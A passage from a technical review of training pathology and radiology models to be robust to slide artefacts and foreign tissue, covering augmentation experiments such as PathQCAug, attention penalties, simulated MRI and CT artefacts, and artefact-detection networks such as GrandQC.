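Here π is the probability of altering an image, t is a random insertion, and E_t is the average over all insertions the recipe can produce. Training estimates this average by drawing one insertion at a time, because it cannot be computed exactly. Every choice about the type, size, position and coverage of insertions affects the objective through the distribution of t.

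An optional consistency term aims more directly at invariance, by penalising a change in the prediction when the artefact is added:

L_total(θ) = L(θ) + λ E₍ₓ,ₜ₎ d(f_θ(x), f_θ(t(x))),

where d measures the distance between the two predictions and λ sets how much that distance counts.

Suppose a model gives a diseased image a 95% probability of disease without the artefact and 70% with it. With the usual logarithmic loss, −ln p, the two losses are 0.05 and 0.36, with an average of 0.20. The consistency penalty, which is the squared difference between the predictions, is 0.0625. A second model gives 60% both times. Its average loss is much higher, at 0.51, but its consistency penalty is zero. If the penalty's weight, λ, is above about 5, the second model has the lower total loss even though it is less useful. The weight therefore has to be small enough that a model cannot lower its total loss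 by becoming equally unsure about every image.

The consistency term never uses y, so a developer can also apply it to images without a diagnosis. Hospitals have far more of those.

PathQCAug did not include such a term, so we can't tell from its results whether one would help. Some evidence comes from a related problem, training cancer detectors to work on slides from other hospitals. In *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?*, Tomar, Binder and Kleppe (2024) trained each model on both the tissue image and a black-and-white picture of its cell nuclei, and penalised the squared distance between the features the network computed for the two. This encouraged the network to rely on the shape and arrangement of nuclei, which vary less between hospitals than colour and texture do.

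Average accuracy on other hospitals' slides was 91.8% with the penalty and 87.8% without it, with the nuclear pictures included in training in both cases. The benefit depended heavily on which hospital supplied the training data. For one hospital, the penalty raised accuracy from 81.4% to 92.2%, while for another it made almost no difference (91.8% with the penalty and 92.1% without).

Because a full tissue image is hard to match to a picture of its nuclei, Tomar and colleagues kept the penalty off (λ = 0) for the first five passes through the data, and half the time they blacked out everything except the nuclei in the tissue image. Matching an image with a bubble to the same image without one should be much easier. But their experiment concerned differences between hospitals, so it gives only a reason to try the consistency term on artefacts.

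### The PathQCAug experiment

Parreño Centeno and colleagues tested PathQCAug on a segmentation task in which the model marks each pixel of a breast-cancer image as tumour or stroma, the connective tissue around a tumour. The model combined CONCH v1.5, a pathology foundation model with about 303 million parameters, and a smaller network of 12.2 million parameters that turned CONCH's features into pixel labels. The team first trained the smaller network alone, then both together.

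They compared four versions of this last stage. One used no augmentation and another pasted in real artefacts. The other two were controls:

- Random erasing used the same masks in the same positions as the real artefacts, but filled them with the average colour of the image plus a little random noise.
- Clean-tissue pasting filled the masks with healthy-looking pieces of slide, meaning tissue without artefacts, and covered almost the same average area (21.0% against 21.3%).

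The team tested the models on 288 patches where the detection network had found artefact over at least 0.5% of the area. They pasted in further artefacts from different slides than the training artefacts, up to a target of 30% coverage in the most severe condition. All the models received the same test images. The table shows macro Dice, the average of the Dice scores for tumour and stroma, over three training runs with different random seeds.

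| Training | Macro Dice with severe inserted artefacts | Gain over no augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.836 ± 0.017 | |
| Clean-tissue pasting | 0.844 ± 0.017 | 0.008 |
| Random erasing | 0.852 ± 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Real artefacts | 0.896 ± 0.007 | 0.059 |

Training on real artefacts gave the best result with every seed. On the same patches before the insertions, the score was 0.9138 without augmentation and 0.9142 with real artefacts, so the extra robustness came with no visible loss of performance on those patches. Inserting artefacts lowered the score by 0.078 for the unaugmented model and by 0.019 for the model trained on real artefacts.

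The gain had a standard deviation of 0.022 across the three runs, each with a different seed, which gives a conventional 95% interval of roughly 0.005 to 0.114. An improvement is likely, but three runs are too few to estimate its size precisely. The interval reflects only the randomness of training, and a different set of patients could shift the result further.

The team also repeated the last stage with CONCH frozen, so that training changed only the small network. Under severe inserted artefacts, the score rose from 0.823 without augmentation to 0.884 with it. This gain of 0.061 is about the same as with a trainable encoder, although both scores are slightly lower. Apparently CONCH's features already contained enough information to distinguish artefacts from tissue, and the small network only had to learn how to use it. A hospital that cannot afford to retrain a large encoder could therefore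 still benefit from augmentation. However, the encoder must still process every altered image, because the artefacts are added to the pixels and features saved from the clean images do not reflect them.

### What the controls rule out

Random erasing tests whether the gain comes just from hiding parts of the image. A model trained on images with holes has to use the surrounding tissue, which could help with any artefact. Random erasing did help, but only about a quarter as much as real artefacts. Since the masks had identical shapes and positions, the remaining difference must come from what was inside them.

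Pasting in clean tissue tests whether any foreign texture with a pasted boundary would work as well as an artefact. The gain was small and appeared in only two of the three runs, which suggests that it would not. This comparison is weaker because the clean pieces were smaller and came from a less varied set, and either difference could have reduced their benefit. The team found matching clean tissue for only 1,148 of the 5,000 artefacts, mostly the smaller ones. The median area was 2,925 pixels for artefacts with a clean match and 6,848 pixels for the whole library.

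Pasting clean tissue also has a disadvantage that Parreño Centeno and colleagues do not discuss. The pasted tissue may be tumour or stroma, but the label still describes the tissue it replaced. If tumour is pasted over stroma, for example, the model is trained to classify visible tumour as stroma. A pen mark does not create this conflict, so some of the gap between real artefacts and clean tissue may reflect wrong labels in the control.

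Another control could fill the same masks with textures from ordinary photographs, which would be detailed and varied but clearly not tissue. If these worked as well as real artefacts, nobody would need to collect and outline artefacts by hand.

The scores also combine two abilities. The reference map doesn't change when an artefact is inserted, so the test counts the pixels covered by the artefact as well as the visible tissue around it. A model can score higher by inferring from the surroundings that a covered area is probably tumour, or by no longer misclassifying visible tissue near an artefact. The improvement on visible tissue matters more for diagnosis. Separate scores for covered and uncovered pixels would show how much of the gain comes from visible tissue.

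The main limitation is that the test resembled the training. The test artefacts were new, but the program resized, softened and pasted them in the same way, and 30% coverage lies within the training range. The artefacts also came from hospitals that had contributed slides for training. Only the model given real artefacts was trained on images made this way. If the test had used patches of flat colour, random erasing might well have performed best. The library also treats all artefacts as one class, so the experiment did not leave out a type, such as bubbles, and then test on it.

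The 288 patches already contained some natural artefacts, so the scores from before any were pasted in give a little evidence about those. Augmentation made almost no difference to these scores (0.9138 and 0.9142). This is only weak evidence against the method, because a patch needed just 0.5% artefact to be included, and if most were close to that threshold there was little to gain. But so far the method has only been shown to improve results on pasted artefacts.

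### Motion in MRI and metal in CT

Pasting an artefact into an image works when the artefact occupies one part of the image. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT), the scanner calculates the image from raw measurements, and a disturbance in a few of them can spread across the whole image, so a realistic simulation has to alter the measurements.

An MRI scanner measures the spatial frequencies of the image, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail, and the patient may move before it has collected them all. If F(k) is the measurement at frequency k for a patient who lies still, shifting the patient by a distance d changes it to

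F′(k) = F(k) e^(−2πi k·d).

To imitate a sudden movement, a program converts a clean image into frequencies, applies the movement's effect to those that the scanner would have measured afterwards, and converts the result back. The mismatch between the altered and unaltered frequencies produces blur and faint repeated outlines. The damage depends on both the distance moved and the timing. Low frequencies carry most of the contrast, so a movement while the scanner is collecting them usually does more damage than the same movement at another time.

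CT scanners measure how much of an X-ray beam gets through the body from many directions. Metal blocks most of the beam along some paths, which causes bright and dark streaks in the reconstructed image. A simulation can add a metal object to a clean scan, calculate what the detectors would measure, weaken the signal and add noise on the paths through the metal, and reconstruct the image. The resulting streaks depend on the patient's anatomy, unlike streaks pasted onto a clean scan.

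These simulations are approximations. Stored MRI images usually contain the strength of the signal but not its phase, so the phase has to be estimated when simulating artefacts from them. Simulating motion as a single shift also leaves out movements such as nodding and swallowing. CT scanners may run their own metal correction before anyone sees the image, so a model that copes with every simulated streak could still misread the streaks that remain after correction.

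The best test of training on simulated motion would use two scans of the same patient, one taken while the patient was still and one with real movement. Specialists could diagnose the patient from the still scan, and comparing the model's answers on the two scans would show how much the movement changed them. Such pairs are harder to get for metal artefacts, because implant surgery also changes the anatomy around the implant.

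### When the training goes wrong

A model can learn to recognise the pasting instead of the artefact. Softening the mask hides the sharpest edge, but a cut-out is still slightly blurrier than the surrounding image if it has been enlarged, and its colours may come from a different staining batch. Jurgas and colleagues found that, after augmentation, their detector recognised marker less well on slides from another collection, and they suggest better filtering at the edges of inserted marker. A model with this fault typically improves a lot on pasted artefacts and little or not at all on natural ones.

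A developer can check whether a model reacts to the seam around a pasted artefact by moving a piece of ordinary stroma to another place within the stroma of the same image, with the usual resizing and softening. The correct answer stays the same, so if the prediction changes, the seam is probably the cause. The PathQCAug controls are somewhat reassuring. Both had the same kind of softened boundary as the real artefacts, but neither produced much of the gain, so familiarity with the boundary is not enough by itself to explain it. A model might still use the boundary to find where an artefact begins.

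Inserting an artefact can also make the label false by covering the only sign of disease. The image is still labelled "cancer" but shows none, so the model can most easily reduce its error by associating the artefact with cancer. At PathQCAug's settings, a very small lesion would disappear in roughly one training image in ten (half of the images, times 21% coverage). This matters more for a few cancer cells in a lymph node than for tumour and stroma, which often fill large areas. False alarms on healthy images with artefacts are a sign that the model has learned this association.

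If someone has outlined the lesions, the program that adds the artefacts can reject any placement that hides too much of one. In segmentation, it can also exclude the covered pixels from the loss so that the model is not trained to predict what the artefact hides. Without outlines, the developer can use smaller artefacts or have a specialist check a sample of the altered images. If nobody checks, the consistency term makes the problem worse, because it trains the model to give the same confident answer even when an artefact covers the lesion.

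Heavy augmentation may also lower accuracy on clean images, since many of the training images are then harder than those the model will be used on. PathQCAug showed no such loss, possibly because half of its training images stayed unaltered. But Parreño Centeno and colleagues report only one setting for artefact frequency and coverage, so it is unclear how much further a developer could raise them. The safest approach is to increase both gradually and measure accuracy on clean images at each step, separately for each diagnosis and for small lesions, because the overall average can stay level while the model gets worse at finding the smallest tumours.

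## Adding foreign tissue to whole-slide training

PathQCAug's library of artefacts included some floaters, but the program pasted them over parts of single images. A real floater often lies beside the patient's tissue, so a whole-slide model divides its attention between the two. To train the model to ignore such floaters, a developer has to add foreign tissue to the slide's bag of patches.

Foreign tissue is harder to ignore than dust or bubbles, which don't look like any kind of tissue. A floater consists of real cells, often as well preserved as the patient's own, and it may contain a real tumour. The only thing wrong with it is that it is on the wrong patient's slide. Irmakci and colleagues explain that a pathologist who finds prostate tissue on a placental slide has to recognise which tissue is which, and then realise that the prostate is there by mistake. Training on one organ doesn't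 require a model to learn either step.

There is some evidence that a model could learn to tell foreign tissue from placenta. The Northwestern team added bladder tissue to one placental slide and plotted the slide's patches on a two-dimensional map of their features. The bladder patches formed a separate group, even though the encoder had learned from ordinary photographs. The classifier still labelled most of them as arteriopathy. The features apparently held enough information to separate bladder from placenta, but nothing in training had taught the model to use it. This is weak evidence, because such maps distort distances.

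### The method step by step

The procedure is much the same as the Northwestern insertion test, except that it takes place during training:

1. Collect slides from other organs, preferably from many patients per organ, and check that they are not contaminated themselves. Cut them into patches at the magnification of the model, run the patches through the same encoder and save the feature vectors.
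2. For each training slide, decide at random whether to contaminate it, with the same probability for every diagnosis.
3. Pick an organ, then a slide, then a number of patches. Neighbouring patches imitate a floater better than scattered ones, because a floater is a single piece of tissue.
4. Append the vectors to the patient's bag and keep the slide's original label.
5. Compute the prediction and the attention share of the inserted patches, and adjust the attention network and the classifier to reduce the loss.

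The program draws new foreign patches each time it returns to a slide. Unlike pasted artefacts, these patches don't require running the encoder again.

If X is the patient's bag, y its label and C the inserted patches, the loss is

L(θ) = E₍X,y₎ [ (1 − π) ℓ(f_θ(X), y) + π E_C { ℓ(f_θ(X ∪ C), y) + λA } ].

The two classification terms are the same as for pasted artefacts, with π the probability of an insertion. The last term is the optional penalty, where A is the attention share of the inserted patches and λ sets the penalty's weight. Nobody has to mark the foreign patches by hand, because the program keeps track of which ones it added.

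It may seem that the classification loss would be enough, since a model that attends to foreign tissue makes mistakes. But the loss lowers attention to foreign tissue only when that tissue pulls the prediction the wrong way. With a linear classifier, raising the scores of all the foreign patches by a small amount ε changes the output by about

εA(1 − A)(g(q) − g(p)),

where g(q) is again the output for the foreign tissue alone and g(p) the output for the patient's. Bladder tumour pulls a prostate model towards "cancer". On a benign slide this increases the loss, so training lowers the tumour's score. On a slide with prostate cancer, it makes the correct answer more confident, so training raises the score. The two effects don't cancel exactly, because mistakes produce larger adjustments than correct answers, but they do work against each other. Umbilical cord, which hardly affected the gestational-age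 estimates, would get almost no correction from the classification loss.

The model can also reduce its errors without lowering its attention to the bladder tissue. If the classifier learns to give bladder tumour a neutral output, g(q) = 0, the contaminated slide's output becomes (1 − A)g(p). This has the same sign as g(p), so the diagnosis doesn't change, but the attention map still highlights the bladder tissue. The penalty acts directly on the attention, whatever the diagnosis.

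A plain penalty on A, the share of attention given to foreign tissue, has little effect when A is close to 1, which is when correction is most urgent. This is because A changes with the scores at a rate of A(1 − A), which is then close to zero. The penalty −ln(1 − A) avoids this problem because its rate of change with the scores is A.

### A worked example

Suppose a program adds 10 foreign patches to a slide with 1,000 patient patches, and the model scores each foreign patch 3 points above the patient's patches, which all score the same. Each foreign patch then weighs e³ ≈ 20.1 times as much as a patient patch, and the share is

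A = (10 × 20.1) / (10 × 20.1 + 1,000) = 16.7%.

If all patches had equal weight, the 10 foreign patches out of 1,010 would receive about 1% of the total. To reduce their share to 0.1%, each foreign patch must have only about a tenth of the weight of a patient patch. Since ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3, a foreign patch's score has to fall from 3 points above a patient patch's score to 2.3 below it, a drop of 5.3 points.

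In general, if the foreign patches score d points above the patient's, a share of A requires

d = ln(A / (1 − A)) + ln(n / m),

with n patient patches and m foreign ones. The same 10 patches are harder to suppress on a small biopsy:

| Foreign score relative to patient's | Share on a 1,000-patch slide | Share on a 100-patch biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 16.7% | 66.8% |
| 0 (par) | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| −2.3 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
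| −4.6 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Real patient patches don't all score the same. If 50 of the 1,000 were cancer and scored 5 points above the rest, the foreign patches, at 3 points above, would receive only 2.3% of the attention. A benign slide has no cancer patches to draw attention away from the foreign tissue, so the penalty matters most there.

The correction also weakens as the share falls. For the plain penalty, the factor A(1 − A) is 0.139 at the example's starting share of 16.7%, 0.010 at par (1%) and 0.001 at the target of 0.1%. The share may therefore fall fairly quickly to 1%, then slowly to 0.1%. A developer could stop penalising below some small share, since a linear classifier that changes its answer at a share of 20% gains nothing from reducing 0.5% to 0.1%.

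### What the model has to learn

Only differences between scores affect the attention weights, so a model can reach the target in more than one way. It can learn a list of tissues to score low (bladder, colon, skin), or learn what prostate looks like and score everything else low. Both produce the same loss if all the inserted tissues are on the list, but they would behave very differently on a tissue that isn't, such as thyroid. A wider range of inserted tissues should make the list harder to learn than the general rule, but only a test on a tissue left out of training can show which the model has learned.

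As in the insertion test, the inserted patches differ slightly in staining from the patient's own. The model could therefore also lower its loss by giving a low score to any patch with unusual staining, whatever organ it came from. This shortcut would miss natural floaters, which share the patient's staining.

Pathology encoders record differences between slides from different sources. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) grouped lymph-node patches from five hospitals by their features from the encoder Phikon-v2. On an index where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match, the groups' agreement was 0.46 with the hospital and 0.00 with the presence of cancer. Slides from one laboratory will differ less than slides from five hospitals, but an attention network needs only a small, consistent difference to tell foreign tissue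 apart. Taking the foreign slides from the same laboratory, scanner and period as the training slides would help. A developer can also insert benign tissue of the same organ from other patients, without a penalty, so that an unfamiliar stain no longer predicts a penalty.

No version of the method deals with a floater from another patient's prostate on a prostate slide. The floater is also prostate tissue, so if it contains cancer, a model that correctly recognises the cancer will attribute it to the wrong patient.

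### What researchers have tested

A limited search found no published study that trained a whole-slide model on inserted foreign tissue. Irmakci and colleagues propose it only briefly, writing that training against high-risk contaminants "may blunt their impact". The loss above is a straightforward way to do this, but nobody appears to have shown that it works, so it isn't an established safeguard for hospitals.

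A first study could reuse the controls from the PathQCAug experiment. It would compare models trained with no insertions, same-organ tissue from other patients, foreign tissue, and foreign tissue plus the penalty. If same-organ insertions helped as much as foreign ones, the benefit would come from larger and more varied bags.

Researchers have tested several related changes to training, but none of their main experiments included foreign tissue. Augmentation across bags is the most similar in name. *Contrastive Cross-Bag Augmentation for Multiple Instance Learning-based Whole Slide Image Classification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates its version with accuracy and other general classification measures, which are not designed to measure resistance to contamination.

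Instance dropout hides some patches during training so that the model cannot depend on only a few of them. *An attention-based multi-resolution model for prostate whole slide image classification and localization* (Li, Gertych and colleagues, 2019) replaced randomly chosen patches with the average colour of the training set, at a dropout rate of 0.5, and used every patch in testing. The model sorted prostate biopsies into benign, low-grade and high-grade. Accuracy was 79.65% without dropout. With dropout, it was 81.86% when the model chose patches for closer examination by attention alone, and 85.11% when it also grouped similar patches. It is unclear from the paper which of these two versions differs from the 79.65% model only in its use of dropout. If it is the 81.86% version, the gain is about 19 of the 860 test slides.

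Dropout might reduce the damage from a single patch that receives far too much attention. But it hides patches at random, so the model gets no information about which ones are foreign. If the model learns to use evidence from more patches, it may also treat more of a floater's patches as evidence.

Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *ASMIL*, found a different fault: the attention a model gives to the same slide can keep shifting from one pass through the training data to the next. To stabilise it, they added a term to the loss that penalises departures from the attention weights of an "anchor", a slowly changing average of the model's own past versions. The anchor also replaces the exponential function with a sigmoid, which levels off for high scores, so that a few patches cannot receive nearly all the weight. With both changes, the F1 score (which combines sensitivity with the proportion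 of positive calls that are correct) of a standard attention model rose from 0.680 to 0.753 on a collection of breast slides.

Spreading attention more evenly does not ensure that it goes to the right tissue. If a tumour patch scores 5 and a foreign patch scores 3, the usual exponential weighting gives the foreign patch about a seventh of the tumour patch's weight, while the sigmoid gives it 96%. Copying the anchor could therefore increase the share of attention given to any foreign tissue that already scores fairly high.

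Ye and colleagues also criticise penalties that summarise attention as a single number, such as its overall evenness, because they don't account for what the patches contain. This criticism applies less to the penalty on foreign patches, which is also a single number but depends on knowing which patches came from elsewhere. The instability they report is still a practical concern, because a low share of attention on foreign patches at the end of training could be partly luck. That share is therefore worth measuring at several points in training and with several random seeds.

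*Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) describes a method closer to the penalty. Its model represents slides through learned visual concepts, and a developer can set unwanted ones to zero during training. On prostate biopsies, the unwanted concepts corresponded to out-of-focus areas and tissue borders. The method depends on someone recognising a concept as irrelevant, which is easier for blur than for a tumour from another organ.

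Fine-tuning the encoder changes the features instead of the attention. Filiot and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Waiv, fine-tuned ten pathology encoders to respond less to the scanner, the stain and the hospital. An index of how far biology outweighs the hospital in the features rose from 0.72 to 0.87 on average and improved for all ten encoders. For Phikon-v2, agreement between the feature groups and the hospital fell from 0.46 to 0.01, while agreement with cancer rose from 0.00 to 0.67. None of the five hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning.

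This fine-tuning would not make a model ignore bladder tissue, because it is meant to preserve biological differences such as the one between bladder and prostate. But it could make it harder for the model to use staining as a shortcut, and so complement foreign-tissue training.

### The objection from rare disease

A model that has learned to ignore bladder tumour in a prostate biopsy may also ignore a rare prostate cancer that looks like it. Irmakci and colleagues raise this problem about a separate model that would screen slides for contaminants. They argue that this model would have to recognise every tissue in every state of disease, including uncommon variants in the organ of interest. A model that good would make the single-purpose diagnostic model unnecessary. The same difficulty arises when one model has to both ignore contaminants and make the diagnosis.

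Inserted examples of a contaminant can far outnumber the examples of a rare cancer that resembles it. Suppose 5 of 2,000 training slides contain the rare cancer. If a fifth of the slides receive foreign tissue and a quarter of the insertions are bladder tumour, each pass through the data has 100 examples that lower the score of bladder-like tumour and 5 that may raise it. If the encoder gives the two tumours similar features, the rare cancer's score will fall as well. In the worked example, 10 patches of the rare cancer among 1,000 would then receive 0.1% of the attention, and the model would almost certainly miss it. Bladder cancer can also grow into the prostate, in which case the bladder-like tumour on the slide belongs to the patient and is an important finding.

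Training a model to ignore foreign tissue conflicts with some diagnostic tasks. A lymph-node model is meant to detect metastases, which are cancer that has spread from another organ. Training it to ignore inserted breast cancer would teach it to miss metastases from the breast.

Blood raises the same problem in the placenta. If the encoder's features don't capture the layers that distinguish an intervillous thrombus from loose blood, no attention network can lower the score of one without lowering the other, so reducing false detections of thrombi will cause the model to miss more real ones. Irmakci and colleagues note that these thrombi have no clear clinical significance and are worth recognising mainly because people confuse them with other lesions, so missing a few is much less serious than missing a cancer.

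One option is to insert the tissues most likely to contaminate slides at a particular hospital or laboratory. A hospital that takes prostate biopsies through the skin could insert normal skin, and one that takes them through the rectum could insert normal bowel. A laboratory that puts umbilical cord in the same block as the membranes could insert cord. These tissues are common on the slides, can make up a large part of them, and are unlikely to resemble the disease. This approach avoids most of the conflict and seems the best place to start, but the model may remain vulnerable to the bladder tumour that caused most of the false positives in the Northwestern prostate experiment. The choice of tissues also has to be reviewed when the hospital changes its procedures or another hospital adopts the model.

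Testing on rare variants is necessary whichever tissues a developer inserts, although it can only detect harm, not prevent it. The test should compare versions of the same model trained with and without foreign tissue, using slides of each uncommon cancer, because overall accuracy would barely change even if the model missed every one of these cases. Enough cases are hard to find. Even if a model detects all 30 examples of a variant, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Most hospitals would have to pool their slides to estimate the rate more precisely.

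A third reply is to use position. A floater often lies apart from the main tissue, so a model might ignore a bladder-like tumour on bare glass but not one in the middle of a biopsy core. Ordinary attention pooling cannot do this because it ignores where patches lie, and supplying their positions may not be enough. In *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built artificial bags of 50 handwritten digits in which only the arrangement distinguished positive bags, where the five odd digits lay close together, from negative ones. Attention pooling had an AUROC of 0.505, about chance. A model that also linked each item to its neighbours reached only 0.684 when all its parts trained together, but 0.987 when the researchers first trained the part that uses appearance, froze it, and then trained the part that uses position.

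On real prostate biopsies, shuffling the patch positions lowered that model's AUROC from 0.943 to 0.905, so it used the arrangement of the tissue. But the team did not test foreign tissue, and the design is poorly suited to detecting isolation because it links each patch to its eight nearest neighbours, however far away they are. In an isolated floater of 14 patches, each patch would link only to others in the floater, and the model would have no direct measure of the gap around it. A developer would have to supply that separately, for example as the size of each connected piece of tissue and its distance from the next.

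Even then, isolation is an unreliable sign of contamination. Needle biopsies break, and a detached fragment may hold the patient's only visible cancer. Contamination inside the block can also lie right against the patient's tissue. The placenta picks up contaminants because of its spongy structure, and Irmakci and colleagues describe it as especially likely to do so. If the training program always placed foreign tissue on empty glass, the model could learn to dismiss every small detached piece. Position could reasonably lower the score of tissue that also looks foreign, but position alone should not exclude a fragment.

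## Adding an artefact class to the model

The training methods described so far are meant to produce a model that gives the same diagnosis with or without foreign material. Another approach is to train the model to label the material as a separate class. A prostate model, for example, could label regions "tumour", "benign" or "artefact". The laboratory then knows to cut a new section if a fold hides the tissue. The extra class also means that the model doesn't have to classify a pen stroke as tumour or benign.

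### Three designs

The simplest design adds "artefact" to the diagnostic model's list of classes. One network then detects artefacts and makes the diagnosis, on the organ and at the magnification that the diagnosis needs. But someone has to label artefacts in the diagnostic training images, and a patch with tumour under thin ink belongs to two classes when the model can assign only one. A separate yes-or-no output for artefact allows both to be recorded.

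Another option is a separate segmenter, a network that outlines artefacts before the diagnostic model runs. A hospital can use one segmenter with many diagnostic models, and also to monitor slide quality. However, the developers have to decide what counts as an artefact without knowing the diagnostic task. Loose blood is irrelevant to most diagnoses, but a model that looks for clots in the placenta can't discard every region of blood.

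A clean-only detector learns only from artefact-free tissue and flags whatever it cannot reconstruct. Nobody has to list or outline the artefacts, so in principle it can find kinds that nobody anticipated. However, a rare tumour may be as hard to reconstruct as a bubble, so the detector may flag it too.

Whole-slide models use labels that describe entire slides. Nearly every slide has some artefact, so the artefact class has to apply to patches instead. If qᵢ is the estimated probability that patch i is an artefact, the model could multiply that patch's attention weight by 1 − qᵢ and then rescale all the weights to sum to one.

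### The loss for an extra class

Suppose a diagnostic model has K classes and gives class k a score oₖ. Adding an artefact class with its own score o_art changes the predicted probabilities to

pₖ(x) = exp(oₖ) / [exp(o_art) + Σⱼ exp(oⱼ)],

p_art(x) = exp(o_art) / [exp(o_art) + Σⱼ exp(oⱼ)],

where the sums run over the K diagnostic classes. If D is the set of diagnostic images with labels y, and B a set of artefact images, the loss is

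L(θ) = E_D [−ln p_y(x)] + β E_B [−ln p_art(x)].

The weight β controls how much the artefact images count.

For example, a smear of ink might score 2 for tumour and 0 for benign. With only those two classes, the probability of tumour is 88%. Adding an artefact class, for which the smear scores 5, lowers the probability of tumour to 5% and gives artefact a probability of 95%.

Training raises the artefact score only for images that resemble those in B. If B contains bubbles, folds and pen marks, the model can lower its loss by detecting dark curved edges and unnatural colours, which may not help it recognise a cotton fibre. Suppose the fibre has the same diagnostic scores as the ink but scores −3 for artefact. The probability of artefact is then 0.6%, and the model still gives tumour a probability of 88%. A low artefact probability therefore means only that the image does not look like the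 training artefacts, and it may still contain an artefact of another kind.

Blur, ink and dust share little except that they are not normal tissue, so merging all the types into one class may give the model few common features to learn. It is also hard to predict how the model will classify unfamiliar material. Weng and colleagues give the example of HistoROI, a tissue classifier for breast cancer with an artefact class. On a public set of colon patches, it put 97% of the background patches in the artefact class. This mistake was harmless, but the model could just as easily have put another unfamiliar texture in a diagnostic class.

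### Segmenters trained on known artefacts

Weng and colleagues developed GrandQC, a separate segmenter. They trained its artefact network on 420 slides that analysts annotated by hand. The network sorts pixels into artefact-free tissue, background and five groups of artefact: bubbles and slide edges, blur, pen marks, folds, and dark spots or foreign objects.

The Dice scores of 0.919 to 0.938 in the paper's abstract are for artefact-free tissue. Scores for individual artefact classes were mostly lower, largely because the network confused one type with another. That confusion matters little if the user only wants to know which tissue is usable. But a detector can score well on artefact-free tissue while missing many artefacts. If artefacts covered a tenth of the tissue on a slide, a detector that flagged nothing would score 0.95. GrandQC's test slides contained artefacts by design, so 0.95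 isn't a fair baseline for its scores.

The test set contained 318 slides of four organs from one pathology department, where an experienced technician deliberately created the artefacts. The artefact types were the same as in training, but some examples looked different. The network mistook about a quarter of the foreign-object area for bubbles, and Weng and colleagues attribute this to the synthetic threads the technician used as foreign objects.

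GrandQC misclassified melanin, the pigment in many melanomas, as air bubbles. Its developers added pigmented melanomas to the training set, but the error still occurs in some very dark melanomas of the eye. Because GrandQC labels each type of artefact separately, users can ignore the bubble class on melanoma slides, which they could not do if all artefacts shared one class. On slides from one department, GrandQC also misclassified fat as dark spots.

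Parreño Centeno and colleagues did use a merged class in the detection network for their experiments described above. Their dataset, PathQC-3C, has 1,661 annotated regions from 1,194 slides covering 32 categories of cancer or tissue. The network's loss combines cross-entropy with a term that rewards a high Dice score. A two-class version, with tissue and everything else, outlined tissue just as well (0.972 against 0.970) but could not distinguish ruined tissue from bare glass.

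The network's Dice score for artefacts was 0.756 in development and only 0.41 to 0.46 on three held-out cohorts, but these figures are not directly comparable. In development, the team pooled the pixels of all the image crops before calculating the score. For the held-out cohorts, they calculated a score for each region and averaged them, so a region with a speck of dust counted as much as one with a large fold. If a detector scores 0.9 on the fold and 0 on the speck, the average is 0.45, but the pooled score is close to 0.9. Part of the apparent drop may therefore come from the different scoring methods.

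The highest achievable score is also unclear, because no second group of experts outlined the same artefacts independently, and two people may well disagree about where a blurred area ends. Decisions about whole patches were more accurate than the outlines. When the rule was to keep a patch if it had at most 1% artefact and at least 50% tissue, the network's estimates and the annotations led to the same decision for 89% to 94% of patches 512 pixels wide.

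On the same held-out regions, GrandQC's Dice score for artefacts was lower by 0.243 to 0.286 on average. This comparison favours the newer network, which was trained on the same definition of artefact that the test used. GrandQC works at a lower resolution and has no class for floaters or knife marks, both of which PathQC-3C counts as artefacts. These missing classes may explain part of the gap, but Parreño Centeno and colleagues do not report results for each artefact type, so it is unclear how much.

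Floaters are hard to include in an artefact class because their correct label depends on the slide. A piece of normal colon should be labelled "tissue" on a colon slide and "artefact" on a prostate slide, even if the two pieces look identical. The PathQC-3C network takes crops about 0.5 mm across, while an average floater covers 1 mm², so a crop may show only the floater. The network then has no way to detect that the colon is out of place. Giving it the name of the expected organ as a second input would at least make the task possible.

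### Patch classifiers trained on known artefacts

Kanwal and colleagues (2024), in *Equipping computational pathology systems with artifact processing pipelines*, trained five binary classifiers, which they call experts, one each for blood, blur, bubbles, folds and damaged tissue, and combined their outputs. The best combination had a sensitivity of 97.9% and an F1 score of 0.86 on data from outside the training set. The tests covered other hospitals and cancer types, but only artefact types the experts had been trained to find. A developer can add an expert for a new type without retraining the others, but someone has to notice the new type first.

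*HistoART* (Kahaki, Webber and colleagues, 2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration, compared three patch classifiers on a dataset that Kanwal and colleagues had released. The pathology foundation model UNI, after fine-tuning, reached an AUROC of 0.995. An ordinary network pretrained on photographs and fine-tuned in the same study reached 0.977, and a classifier built from hand-designed measures of texture and colour reached 0.940. All six artefact types in the test were also in the training set.

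The 95% confidence interval for UNI, 0.994 to 0.995, is misleadingly narrow because the 10,258 test patches came from only ten slides, and patches from one slide tend to resemble each other. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that the detector works at a particular cut-off, because AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks patches. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the ordinary network detected only 30% of marker patches, despite an AUROC of 0.946 for that type.

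A more practical problem is that about 91% of the test patches were artefacts, far more than on an ordinary slide. The reported precision (0.990) and sensitivity (0.982) imply that UNI wrongly flagged about 92 of the 965 clean patches, or nearly one in ten. If artefacts made up 5% of patches, the middle of the range Weng and colleagues report by area, 1,000 patches would produce about 49 correct flags and 90 false ones. A hospital would therefore need a stricter cut-off, which would miss more artefacts.

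### Inserting artefacts to train a detector

Jurgas and colleagues tested their pasted artefacts by training a patch classifier with and without them. They report in the abstract that AUROC rose by 0.01 to 0.10, depending on the type of artefact, but the full results are more mixed. The table shows the change in AUROC compared with training on the annotated artefacts alone.

| Artefact type | Same collection (ACROBAT) | New collection (ANHIR) | Radboud University slides |
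|---|---|---|---|
| Air bubbles | −0.001 | +0.014 | +0.107 |
| Dust | +0.069 | +0.016 | +0.011 |
| Tissue folds | +0.114 | +0.055 | +0.004 |
| Ink | −0.049 | −0.017 | −0.011 |
| Marker | +0.003 | −0.029 | −0.006 |
| Blur | −0.013 | +0.024 | +0.018 |
| All types | +0.021 | +0.011 | +0.020 |

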